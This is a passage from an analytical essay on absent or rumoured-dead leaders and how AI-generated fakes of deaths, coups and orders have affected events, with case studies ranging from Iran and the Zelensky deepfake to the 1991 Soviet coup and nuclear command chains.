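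No coup followed, and the Guards had good reasons not to attempt one. CBS News explains that much of their authority comes from their connection to the supreme leader's office. Without it, many Iranians might see them as just another branch of the military. Overthrowing Khamenei would also have gained them little if they were already making most of the decisions. He resembles the captive king of the earlier cases in that his circle needs him in office, though nobody has shown that he is incapacitated or a captive. Iran is a case of quiet capture if he is too ill to govern, but if he is making the main decisions by courier or audio link, it is a wartime government with an injured and unusually dependent leader.

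### Why has he stayed out of sight?

*Injury* explains the early months well. If the CNN source was right, it explains the later months less well, because a broken foot and some cuts should have healed long before December. The more serious injuries that Reuters reported would explain a longer absence. Reuters also suggested that a man with supreme religious and political authority might need to look stronger than his recovery allowed. Farzan Sabet, a researcher in Geneva, told Williams (2026, *Mojtaba Khamenei absence signals shifting role for Iran leader*) that Khamenei was probably not "publicly presentable" and probably also feared that enemies could use an appearance to track him.

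*Fear of assassination* is reasonable, but it explains Khamenei's absence from public better than the lack of any recording of his voice. Israel had indicated that it would target any new supreme leader, and the strike that killed Khamenei's father came without warning during diplomatic talks. Yet Vahidi appeared at the funeral in July, even though the same strike had killed his predecessor as head of the Guards. Khamenei could record two minutes of audio in a shelter, mention that day's news and have someone carry the file out, as someone presumably carries out his handwritten notes. A courier could lead an enemy back to him, but his complete silence still suggests that he is unable to speak well or that someone prefers him not to.

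*Wartime cohesion* explains why supporters tolerated Khamenei's absence, but not why he was absent. Loyal preachers presented it as a virtue, and one said it spoke well of his character that nobody had ever seen him. Shia Muslims in Iran also believe in a hidden twelfth imam who will return, so an unseen leader has a religious precedent. Vakil told CNN in March that Khamenei could stay out of view for a while if institutions kept working, but that after the war the elite would need clearer signs that he could exercise authority. The June deal collapsed within weeks, so Iran has not yet had a long enough peace to test that prediction.

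Khamenei's absence may suit the Guards and other officials, which would explain why nobody powerful seems to be pressing him to appear. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told CNN that negotiators could protect themselves by attributing views to Khamenei, whether or not he held them, because he was not there to contradict them. However, benefiting from his absence does not show that they planned it. The Guards would also gain from a short, convincing recording of a leader who supported them, and they have not produced one.

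Injury and fear probably account for most of the Iranian leader's absence. The war and the Guards' interests explain why it has not yet led to an open struggle for power. An undisclosed death would also explain the missing recordings, but it would mean that the president and the judiciary had lied about meeting him, for months in the president's case, while foreign intelligence services were searching for him.

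### What AI added

In Israel the rumour began with old footage, a missed meeting and an interrupted interview, so people could have spread it in any earlier war, without AI. By April, AFP's journalists had published more than 500 debunks of false claims about the war, and only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI.

AI mattered more once Netanyahu replied. Before people knew about deepfakes, a live briefing with reporters would probably have convinced nearly everyone. In 2026 doubters could dismiss the briefing and every later appearance by pointing to some small flaw, and Grok and a faulty detector seemed to confirm their suspicions. People have long refused to believe real appearances, as the 2009 talk of Kim Jong Il's doubles shows. But a story about a double is complicated and requires a willing actor, whereas by 2026 anyone could plausibly say that a video was AI-generated.

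In Iran the main problem was a lack of footage. Without AI, Iranians would still have had a leader who sent written messages, missed his father's funeral and had never met his own foreign minister. Fear of another strike gave him a reason to hide whether or not he was fit. The invented speeches helped to rally supporters and gave opponents something to mock, but there is little sign that they changed who held power.

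As far as outsiders can tell, Iran's officials have not tried to end the doubts about their leader by faking a realistic, newly dated speech, which is surprising because one might have helped them. They may have feared that Israeli or American analysts would expose a fake, which would have looked like an admission that he was dead or dying. They may also have seen no need for one, since the officials and commanders who mattered were already obeying orders issued in his name.

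The fakes that state-backed media did circulate may still backfire. If Khamenei recovers and records a genuine address, many Iranians may doubt it because they will already have seen fake videos of him giving speeches.

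## Have fabricated deaths, coups and orders moved events?

As far as outsiders can tell, recent fabrications have had small, brief effects at most. A false report that an American president was hurt moved share prices for a few minutes in 2013, and a fake coup in France prompted a worried message from an African leader in 2025. There is no sign that an AI fake has made soldiers change sides, though forged papers did for a few hours in Paris in 1812, when the ruler was too far away to answer.

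| Fabrication | Medium | Known reach | First answer | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama injured, April 2013 | One tweet from a hacked account | About 2 million followers | Minutes | US shares briefly fell about 1% |
| Volodymyr Zelensky orders surrender, March 2022 | Deepfake on a hacked news site | Unclear | Same day | None |
| Vladimir Putin declares martial law, June 2023 | Fake address on hacked stations | Several border regions | Same day | None |
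| Valerii Zaluzhny urges revolt, November 2023 | Deepfake videos | Unclear | Within days | None |
| Coup in Côte d'Ivoire, May 2025 | Text and mislabelled footage | Unclear | Within days | None |
| Marco Rubio contacts officials, June 2025 | Cloned voice and text messages | At least five people | Two to three weeks | None |
| Coup in France, December 2025 | AI video of reporters | Over 12 million views | About a week, from the president | A foreign leader's enquiry |
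| Burkinabe troops sent to Iran, March 2026 | AI news bulletin | Over 500,000 views for one post | Soon after | None |
| Donald Trump dead, September 2026 | Text | Unclear | By 4 September | None |
| Anthony Albanese collapses, October 2026 | AI video | Unclear | Same day, from a fact-checker | None |
| Putin dead, November 2026 | Text and a still image | Unclear | Next day, by appearing | None |

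### Forged orders

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body well and the voice was too deep. The government had warned two weeks earlier that a fake surrender might appear. Zelensky replied on the day the fake was posted with a video of his own. He had been filming himself in Kyiv since the first days of the war, so soldiers knew how he looked and spoke. They could also ask their own commanders whether to surrender.

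In June 2023, radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine carried a fake address in which Putin appeared to say that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declare martial law in three border regions and tell residents to move deeper into Russia. Armed groups had crossed the border in the preceding weeks, which made the news more believable. The Kremlin blamed hackers that day, and no mass flight followed. In Naunihal Singh's account, coup plotters want a broadcast that reaches everyone at once, but these forgers seem to have had no troops ready to take advantage of it.

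The fake videos of November 2023 came closest to a call for a coup. In them, General Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces, appeared to accuse Zelensky of having one of the general's aides killed, and urged people to rise up against the president. A grenade had killed an aide a few days earlier, and the two men's disagreements were already public. But Zaluzhny was free and could easily be reached, and officials soon called the videos fake. Zelensky dismissed him three months later, and the army accepted the dismissal.

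allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* describes an AI-made bulletin in which a Burkina Faso state television presenter announced that the country's ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. An account called Scoop Africa published it at 1:04 a.m. on 1 March 2026, and a related account shared it four minutes later. The state broadcaster quickly disowned it. The bulletin could embarrass Traoré, but it would not have sent troops to Iran, because soldiers receive deployment orders from their commanders. A forger would have had to deceive someone in the chain of command to move them.

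### Coups that never happened

On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI video in which reporters in Paris described a takeover by an unnamed colonel. He told AFP that he wanted advertising money and hoped to scare people. The video earned him seven euros, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025).

President Emmanuel Macron later said that an unnamed African leader had written to ask what was happening in France. LBC, a British radio station, reported that French officials asked Facebook to remove the video and that the company said the video broke no rules. Macron then called the company himself, without success. The teenager deleted the video after French journalists contacted him.

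Macron's own account is the only evidence for the leader's message, and he was calling for stricter regulation of platforms (Abo Marq, 2025, *France's Macron Upset With Facebook*). Still, the story is believable. If true, it shows that a fake coup can worry a head of state, and that he could easily check it by writing to Macron, who had supposedly lost power.

In May 2025, cruder posts falsely claimed that soldiers had overthrown Côte d'Ivoire's president, Alassane Ouattara. Some carried footage of crowds and burning buildings supposedly filmed in Abidjan, the largest city. The state's cybersecurity agency denied the coup, and Ouattara won another term that October. The rumour was less far-fetched than the French one because soldiers had taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2020. *Four ridiculous claims on coups in West Africa*, by the fact-checking organisation DUBAWA,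 describes how the region's turmoil helped coup stories to spread. DUBAWA also found a deepfake from June 2025 in which a supposed military aide said that plotters had offered her €500,000 to assassinate Traoré.

European audiences saw similar fabrications. In October 2025, an AI video showed soldiers bursting into Spain's parliament and arresting politicians (Dirga, 2025, *Video of Spanish coup a case of AI imagination*).

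Governments may invent coups too. In January 2026 Burkina Faso's junta claimed to have stopped one. Nina Wilén, an Africa specialist at the Egmont Institute in Belgium, a think tank, called the story very unlikely, according to an AFP report carried by Seneweb (2026). A false claim like this could do more harm than a viral video, because the government can arrest people for the alleged plot.

### Deaths announced in text

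The case with the largest measured effect in the table is a single false tweet. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and wrote that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares fell about 1%, then recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House had denied the report. Traders, and probably some automatic trading programs, reacted because the tweet came from a trusted news agency.

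The rumours of autumn 2026 also needed little technology. In early September a routine notice that Vice President JD Vance would brief the press led people to post that Trump, who was 80, had died. IBTimes UK's *Is Donald Trump Dead?* (2026) reports that the White House angrily denied the claim.

On 25 November an account on X claimed that Russia had confirmed Putin's death. The post broke off in the middle of the word "dead", followed by "View more", which looked like a link but was ordinary text. Its video was one still image with music. Putin spoke at a conference in Moscow the next day, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). A self-described parody account had used the same trick on 2 November.

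Only the Albanese rumour depended on AI. A video posted on 5 October seemed to show Australia's prime minister falling face first off a small stage, and the accompanying text asked whether he was ill or the target of an assassination attempt. Lead Stories compared it with real footage of his arrival in Fiji that day, in which he did not fall. The fake Albanese also had misshapen hands. Lead Stories also found that a blurry video shared later that month as an attack on Benjamin Netanyahu was 2013 footage of a Bulgarian politician.

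A forger can announce a leader's death in text alone because nobody expects to hear from someone who has died. A fake order is more convincing if the leader seems to give it himself, and the forgers of the Zelensky, Putin and Zaluzhny messages all imitated the men themselves. AI has therefore probably helped forgers fake orders and resignations more than deaths.

### Mali and Niger in 2026

On 25 April 2026, jihadists and Tuareg separatists attacked Mali's capital and the junta's stronghold at Kati, as well as several other towns, and killed the defence minister. Seneweb's *Unprecedented attacks, uncertainty over Goita's fate* (2026), another AFP report, said that nobody had seen or heard the junta's leader, General Assimi Goïta, since the attacks began. An unnamed security source said he was safe in a special forces camp, and other sources said that the army's chief of staff and the head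 of intelligence were wounded.

One reader commented under the article that Goïta had been shot dead. When another advised people to watch state television, a third replied that the channel was showing archive footage. These are anonymous comments on a Senegalese website, but they show that people could doubt both his survival and the proof of it without a fake video prompting them.

Goïta reappeared after about three days. Semafor's *Mali leader makes first public appearance since insurgent attacks* (2026) included a photograph of him meeting Russian officials, which his office had released. He also visited the wounded in hospital and spoke briefly on the evening news, according to UNN's *Situation in Mali* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said that its forces had helped to prevent a coup. The known attackers were insurgents, so the attacks would count as a coup attempt only if people inside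 the state took part. Mali did investigate at least five soldiers over the attacks, according to Martin's *Mali probes soldiers over role in Jihadi attacks* (2026).

Those three days would have been a good time to release a fake resignation or a fake picture of Goïta's body, but no such fake is known to have affected the fighting. The technology was available. In September the Timbuktu Institute, a think tank in Dakar, published a study of how each side in Mali's war uses AI. According to Africanews' *Mali’s information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (2026), pro-separatist TikTok accounts presented AI-generated characters as real supporters, while Russia and its Africa Corps, a force that fights for the junta, made the most sophisticated use of AI. allAfrica reports that Russian paramilitaries used AI to spread claims that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers. The jihadists'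 known use was more modest. Timbuktu Institute's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* describes posters they issued in June to advertise films about their April attacks.

On the night of 28 August, Niger's own soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and the capital's airport. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the air base at the airport, and one analyst told the Associated Press that it was unclear who was in control until Russian forces stepped in. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) reports that the junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had still not appeared or commented on Sunday, after the fighting ended. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added the episode to their list of coup attempts.

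Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) says the rebels never gained full control of radio and television and issued no official statement. Reinforcements from outside the capital set off too late, or loyal forces stopped them on the way. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) cites a statement to state television, posted on YouTube, in which a man described as a parachute captain named the units responsible. Even if that identity was false, nothing suggests that the video changed the outcome.

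The rebels could have posted a fake resignation by Tchiani to make up for failing to hold the broadcaster. They may not have thought of it, or may have expected nobody to believe it. It might also have achieved little, because the Russians who helped to defeat them were not waiting to see which side would win, as some Nigerien officers might have been.

Fakes often appear after something real has happened. *Disinformation an easy sell in post-coup Niger* (Bakare and Rolandin, 2023) reports that AFP debunked more than a dozen claims in the weeks after Niger's successful coup in 2023, including misleading videos and manipulated audio. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, people shared AI images of soldiers in fatigues leading him away. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) notes that his escorts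 in the authentic pictures were not wearing fatigues. Anyone who spotted the error might have wrongly doubted the capture itself.

### Why most fakes failed

*The leader could respond.* Zelensky replied within hours, and Putin spoke in public the day after his supposed death. An unconscious president can't do either, and officers may doubt a denial from his spokesman because spokesmen also deny real illnesses and deaths.

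*People had other ways to check.* A fake coup is easier to disprove than a fake death, because anyone in central Paris can see that there are no tanks. To check whether a ruler has died in a guarded clinic, people have to ask the few who can enter it, and those people may be lying. People can still disprove a fake coup when the leader is missing, at least where reporters and residents can speak freely. The Timbuktu Institute found that AI propaganda has more effect in Mali and its allied states because their governments have tightened control of local media and shut out foreign outlets they dislike.

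*Many fakes were poor.* Viewers could notice that Zelensky's head was too large or that Albanese's hands looked wrong. Better generators no longer make these mistakes, so this protection is already disappearing, whether or not the leader is available.

*Few people had reason to expect the news.* A fake that looks ridiculous when a leader is healthy could be persuasive when he is missing. Suppose a convincing picture of a leader's body is five times as likely to circulate if he is dead as if he is alive. An officer who thought there was a 1% chance that the leader was dead would raise it to about 5% after seeing the picture. If the leader had been missing for weeks and the officer already thought the chance was 40%, the same picture would raise it to about 77%.

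*Nobody was ready to act.* The French video came from a teenager who wanted advertising money. Plotters with troops, by contrast, could prepare a fake and release it as the troops moved.

General Claude-François de Malet had most of these advantages in Paris on 23 October 1812. Napoleon was in Russia, weeks away by courier. Malet escaped from the clinic where the government was holding him, put on his uniform and told a National Guard unit that the emperor was dead. He showed them forged Senate documents. Soldiers followed him, freed two generals from prison and arrested the minister of police. When the commander of the Paris garrison asked to see the orders, Malet shot him. The plot collapsed that morning when officers at headquarters overpowered Malet. One of them knew of letters that Napoleon had written after the date of his supposed death.

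Malet's case is strong evidence that a false report of a ruler's death can mobilize soldiers when he can't respond, and that his absence doesn't guarantee that the plot will succeed. Modern communications would normally expose such a lie much faster, but a ruler in a coma still couldn't deny it.

### Fakes meant for one person

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging service Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left some of them AI-generated messages imitating Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its diplomats on 3 July. American officials said the attempts had failed.

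A fake that millions of people see usually reaches somebody who can disprove it, but a person who receives a private message may have nobody to check it with. The real Rubio could not deny messages he had not heard about. In September 2024 the American senator Ben Cardin talked on a video call with a fake Dmytro Kuleba, who had just resigned as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious only when the questions grew strange.

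Outsiders know about these two attempts because the targets or their colleagues reported them. If a cloned voice persuaded a colonel to keep his battalion in barracks during a coup, he would have little reason to admit it, and the plotters, if they won, would have none. Fact-checkers mostly investigate widely seen posts, so they have recorded many public fakes that failed but probably very few private ones that worked.

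The bias has limits. A fake that made a whole brigade surrender would leave too many witnesses to stay secret, so the lack of any such report is good evidence that it hasn't happened. But forgers have rarely attempted anything like this. Of the cases in the table, only the Zelensky and Zaluzhny videos asked soldiers to act against their government's wishes. Their failure is weak evidence that such videos can't work, because even if half of them did, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time.

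## What changes when the missing leader controls nuclear weapons?

A fake video cannot launch a nuclear weapon by itself, because launch crews act on coded messages sent through dedicated channels. But a leader's absence is more dangerous in a nuclear state than elsewhere, because officers may disagree about who can lawfully give the order, a foreign government may misread the situation, and instructions written in case the leader dies may take effect by mistake. There is no known case of a deepfake changing a nuclear decision. In the best-documented loss of control during a leader's absence, in the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev's telephone lines and falsely claimed he was ill.

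### How a launch order travels

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules and equipment a state uses to order, authenticate or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and nobody else has to agree. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps. The president contacts a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code printed on a card known as the "biscuit". The centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. Crews check the message against sealed cards from their safes. They could launch land-based missiles within two minutes of receiving the order, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

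A deepfake of the president on television would not authenticate a nuclear order, and neither would a cloned voice on the telephone, unless the forger also had that day's code.

But the code proves only who is giving the order. A president who was confused or held at gunpoint could still read it correctly. The check on his condition therefore depends on the officers who hear him. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask why and bring in senior advisers. Crews in underground bunkers would know too little to ask. If missiles were already on their way, there would be hardly any time for questions. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

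Russia's president also has the authority to order a launch, but other people seem to have a larger part in carrying it out. His "nuclear briefcase", the Cheget, is a communications terminal. The defence minister has another, and the chief of the General Staff probably has a third. According to Russian Life (2025), the president gives the main authorisation, which must be confirmed from the other two terminals. But Lewis and Tertrais (2019), who compare nine nuclear states in *The Finger on the Button*, say that the General Staff holds the launch codes and treat the exact roles of the minister and the chief as an open question.

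North Korea publishes much less. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* explains that a 2013 law gave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the army's supreme commander, and a 2022 law gave it to the president of state affairs. Kim Jong Un holds both posts. The newer law also created a body to assist him, which APLN expects to have little real power. Lewis and Tertrais could only guess who would take over if Kim died. They write that it took a week to appoint a new supreme commander after Kim's father died in 2011.

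| | United States | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a launch | The president | The president, probably with confirmation from two others | Kim Jong Un |
| How others check the order | A code card, then codes that crews hold | Linked terminals, then General Staff codes | Not public |
| Who takes over | The vice president, then the speaker of the House | The prime minister | Not public |
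| Plan for lost contact | None known since the 1990s | A last-resort system called Perimetr | An automatic strike after an attack |

Some states depend less on one person. In Pakistan, a committee of ministers and military chiefs decides whether to use nuclear weapons, by majority vote if its members can't agree. Pakistani officials told Lewis and Tertrais that six civilians would have to be unable to serve before a soldier took over the prime minister's role.

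### Three days at Foros

On 18 August 1991 President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast. He was due to sign a treaty two days later that would have moved power from the Soviet government to the republics. *The August Coup*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reports that the plotters chose their date to prevent the signing. The officers who looked after Gorbachev's nuclear terminal worked in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. At 4:32 that afternoon their television went blank, and their equipment showed that every line had gone dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange.

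Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the testimony these officers gave to prosecutors. When Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, the officer in charge of the watch, asked what had happened, General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told him that the lines should stay off for 24 hours and that the president knew all about it. A general of the KGB, the security service that guarded Gorbachev and ran his communications, told Kirillov that it was none of his business. Meanwhile, the plotters were in Gorbachev's house pressing him to resign, but he refused.

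The next morning the radio announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that an emergency committee was in charge. Vice President Gennady Yanaev took over Gorbachev's duties. The commander of the nuclear team, Colonel Vasil'ev, had spent the night at a military holiday centre with no radio, television or telephone. When he came to relieve the watch, a border guard turned him away but gave him a transistor radio, on which he heard the news. He didn't believe it, because Gorbachev was supposed to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight.

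Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, the officer in Moscow responsible for the president's terminal, heard at 7:45 that a rock slide had broken the cable. He had just learned about the committee from the radio, and testified that he then realized the explanation was false. But neither he nor Vasil'ev could do much about what they knew. Boldyrev's superiors told him to bring the team and its equipment back to Moscow, and he passed on the order.

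During the night of 19 August, Gorbachev recorded a statement on a family video camera, saying that the story of his illness was a lie. His relatives cut the tape into pieces and hid them, hoping that someone could smuggle one out. The recording would have been good evidence of his health and captivity, but his captors controlled every way of getting it to an audience, and the public saw it only after the coup had failed. Yanaev's televised press conference on 19 August did more to shape opinion during the coup. His hands shook visibly when a young journalist asked him a blunt question.

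### Who controlled the Soviet weapons?

The team left Gorbachev's house by 2 p.m. on 19 August and flew to Moscow that evening in the president's plane. By then the memory of Gorbachev's terminal had been wiped, so it was useless. Officers of the General Staff collected the terminal at the airport.

Soviet plans gave the vice president a backup terminal if the president died or lost office, but only the military could switch it on. Tsypkin finds no evidence that anyone switched it on for Vice President Yanaev, who was drunk for much of the coup. Operators in Moscow also disabled the terminals of the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any launch orders from the plotters.

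It is harder to say whether anyone could have launched the weapons. Boldyrev testified that the command system could not work without the president's terminal. But a senior defence official, Yuri Maslyukov, said that the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. The Moscow Times reports that Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper he had complete control of the arsenal and had shut the politicians out. Probably the normal procedure had stopped working but the generals still had another way to fire.

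If so, keeping the weapons from the plotters depended on the generals not siding with them. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) did too, but later printed a correction because his support had not been established and Gorbachev denied it. The doubt matters because Moiseyev says he was in control.

Officials tried to calm people as soon as the coup collapsed. The Soviet foreign minister said that "competent bodies" had kept control and that the structure of command had not changed (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991). The first claim may be true, depending on who counts as competent, but the second is false because the president had lost his terminal. The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

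### Two presidents in hospital

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan lost contact with the military aide who carried his strike plans. Hospital staff stripped him and threw away his clothes with his code card still in them. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. The vice president has his own code card, so the country could still respond without Reagan's.

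The public confusion was greater. Vice President George Bush was on a plane from Texas, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters at the White House, "I am in control here." After Bush, two members of Congress came before Haig in the line of succession, and he was not in the chain that transmits nuclear orders. Officers at the Pentagon could know this and ignore him, but a foreign government watching television might have wondered who was in charge.

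Boris Yeltsin's heart operation in November 1996 went more smoothly because his staff had planned for it. He signed his powers over to the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and took them back less than a day later. Tsypkin recalls that Yeltsin's entourage made a great public fuss about returning the nuclear briefcase to him as soon as he woke from the anaesthetic. The handover made clear who could order a launch at any given time. It gave less assurance that this person was fit to do so, since a man who has just woken from major heart surgery is probably not ready to make such a decision.

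### Kim Jong Un's missing weeks

In April 2020 many people abroad believed that Kim Jong Un, the ruler of nuclear-armed North Korea, was dead or dying. He had missed a celebration of his grandfather's birthday on 15 April. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Seoul website Daily NK then reported that he had needed heart surgery, the next day CNN cited American officials who had seen intelligence that his life might be in danger, and that weekend the celebrity news site TMZ reported his death.

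South Korea's government repeatedly said it saw nothing unusual in the North. It was right, but it would not explain how it knew, and PBS described its record on North Korean events as spotty. DW reported that satellite pictures showed what was probably Kim's train at the resort of Wonsan from 21 April. The pictures helped to locate him but gave little evidence of his health. The New Daily (2020) noted that letters and gifts went out in his name throughout, though an aide could have sent them.

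On 1 May a North Korean defector who had just won a seat in South Korea's parliament said he was 99% sure that Kim had died. The same day, Kim attended the opening of a fertiliser factory, his first public appearance in 20 days, and state media reported it the next morning. Yang's *False Reports of 'Kim Jong-un's Death' on North Korean Broadcast Disproved* lists the officials who were with him.

There is no sign that any army acted on the rumours. Seoul's confidence probably helped, but foreign intelligence might not do as well next time. NPR's *'No Unusual Signs' That Kim Jong Un's Health Is In Danger* (2020) notes that American and South Korean agencies reportedly did not learn of the death of Kim's father in 2011 until North Korea announced it two days later.

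### Two people claim to be in charge

If two people claim authority over nuclear weapons, the officers who run the command system have to choose between them. Codes help only when everyone agrees on who should hold them. In 1991 the Soviet military had to decide whether Yanaev was the lawful successor before giving him a working terminal.

A forged video could affect such a decision. Suppose plotters release a fake in which the president resigns in favour of a vice president who supports them. Officers would normally check with the president's aides or the team that carries his terminal. If the plotters had cut off his communications, as the KGB did at Foros, the video might be the best evidence the officers had. Forgery is therefore most dangerous when plotters also control the private channels, but such plotters already have a good chance of success, and it is unclear how much a fake would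 add.

American officials have twice tried to add a check on a president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour and told officers to check any launch order from the president with him or the secretary of state. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked to be called about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that neither man's instructions would have bound the officers who received them. In an emergency, some officers might have followed the president and others Milley.

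A story about such a dispute can also spread without fake footage, even when no dispute has taken place. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed on a podcast that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nothing corroborated the claim.

### An adversary draws the wrong conclusion

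In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the most direct argument that deepfakes could cause a nuclear war. Dumbacher worries that a fake could convince a leader that an enemy attack has begun or that a missile test is a real strike. American and Russian forces can both launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect enemy missiles but before they land. While checking a warning, American officials might look at satellite data, recent statements by foreign leaders, and social media, so a fake speech could become part of the evidence they consider.

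As an invented example, suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that an ambiguous warning is real. They then see a video of the enemy's president declaring war, which they consider 20 times as likely to appear if an attack is under way as if it isn't. Their estimate rises to about 17%. If they know that such videos are often fake and consider this one only twice as likely to appear during a real attack, their estimate rises to about 2%. Their scepticism helps protect them from forgeries, but it would also make them slower to believe a genuine video in which the enemy's president said that the launch was an accident.

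The steps in this argument have very different support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone fakes a leader's military announcement | Several cases since 2022 |
| Fakes reach the person who can order a launch | Trump has reposted deepfakes |
| Officials consult public sources to check a warning | Dumbacher's account of the process |
| A fake changes their reading of the warning | No known case |
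| A launch follows | No known case |

The known nuclear close calls had causes other than video footage. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In 1995 the Russians briefly treated a research rocket launched from Norway as a possible threat, and Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase. These cases show that a leader can receive a false warning with minutes to respond, but not that a video could cause one.

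In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button, and phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Sending a correction to those phones took 38 minutes. The false alarm fooled the public but not the military, which confirmed that it had detected no missile. Knight-Boyle asks whether, during a crisis or a war with a nuclear adversary, everyone would have assumed that the alert was a mistake, or whether some would have suspected the adversary of disrupting the warning system with a cyberattack. That is a fair worry, but the real case is better evidence than a hypothetical one, and in Hawaii the military's sensor data outweighed the false alert.

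Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues more broadly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that large language models let many more people produce false material in huge amounts. In an excerpt published as Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin adds that analysts must treat plausible false leads as potentially meaningful, which overloads them and leaves less time for decisions. Lin's examples are three invented crises, set in Taiwan, Korea and Europe. The overload is plausible, and an agency could suffer from it without believing any single fake. But Lin also writes that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments than traditional intelligence, and there is little support for that in the public record of nuclear crises.

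Governments may also spread nuclear falsehoods on purpose. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's account of October 2022, when Russia falsely accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare an excuse for using a nuclear weapon himself, and to intimidate Ukraine's allies while Russian troops withdrew from Kherson. In that account, the episode is evidence of deliberate nuclear pressure rather than of a leader being deceived by fakes.

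A leader's real absence could by itself mislead an adversary. If Kim vanished during a crisis, South Korean planners might think he was dying and his forces were leaderless, or that he had gone to a bunker to prepare for war. Either belief might lead them to strike, whether to exploit his weakness or out of fear that he was about to attack. His aides would have a strong reason to hide an illness, since only he can lawfully order a launch and an enemy might see his incapacity as an opportunity. This argument is reasonable, but no such escalation followed Kim's absence in April 2020 or the 2026 rumours about Benjamin Netanyahu, Putin and Trump, all of whom lead states that have, or are widely thought to have, nuclear weapons.

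### Orders that outlive the leader

A state can discourage an attack on its leader by arranging for its weapons to fire if he is killed. North Korea did this openly in a law passed in September 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the leader's command and control. Experts quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* read this as a sign that Kim fears a strike aimed at the leadership.

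The condition would not apply if Kim died in bed or disappeared for three weeks, because nobody would have attacked. But a missile commander who lost contact with Pyongyang might not know the reason. He could have foreign reports that Kim had been killed and an order to fire at once if those reports were true. A convincing fake of Kim's body could make his decision worse, though it is doubtful that it would reach him, because North Korea blocks nearly all foreign media.

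It is also unclear what "automatically" means in practice. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine that launches weapons by itself. The law may instead mean that Kim has given officers orders in advance, or it may be largely a threat. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes Kim as trying to guarantee retaliation while keeping sole control. Orders that let officers launch without him would also give those officers a great deal of power.

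Perimetr, Russia's last-resort system, has a stricter test and still requires people to take part. According to Lewis and Tertrais, officers can use it to send a launch order only if someone has switched it on, explosions on Russian territory have been confirmed, and all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost.

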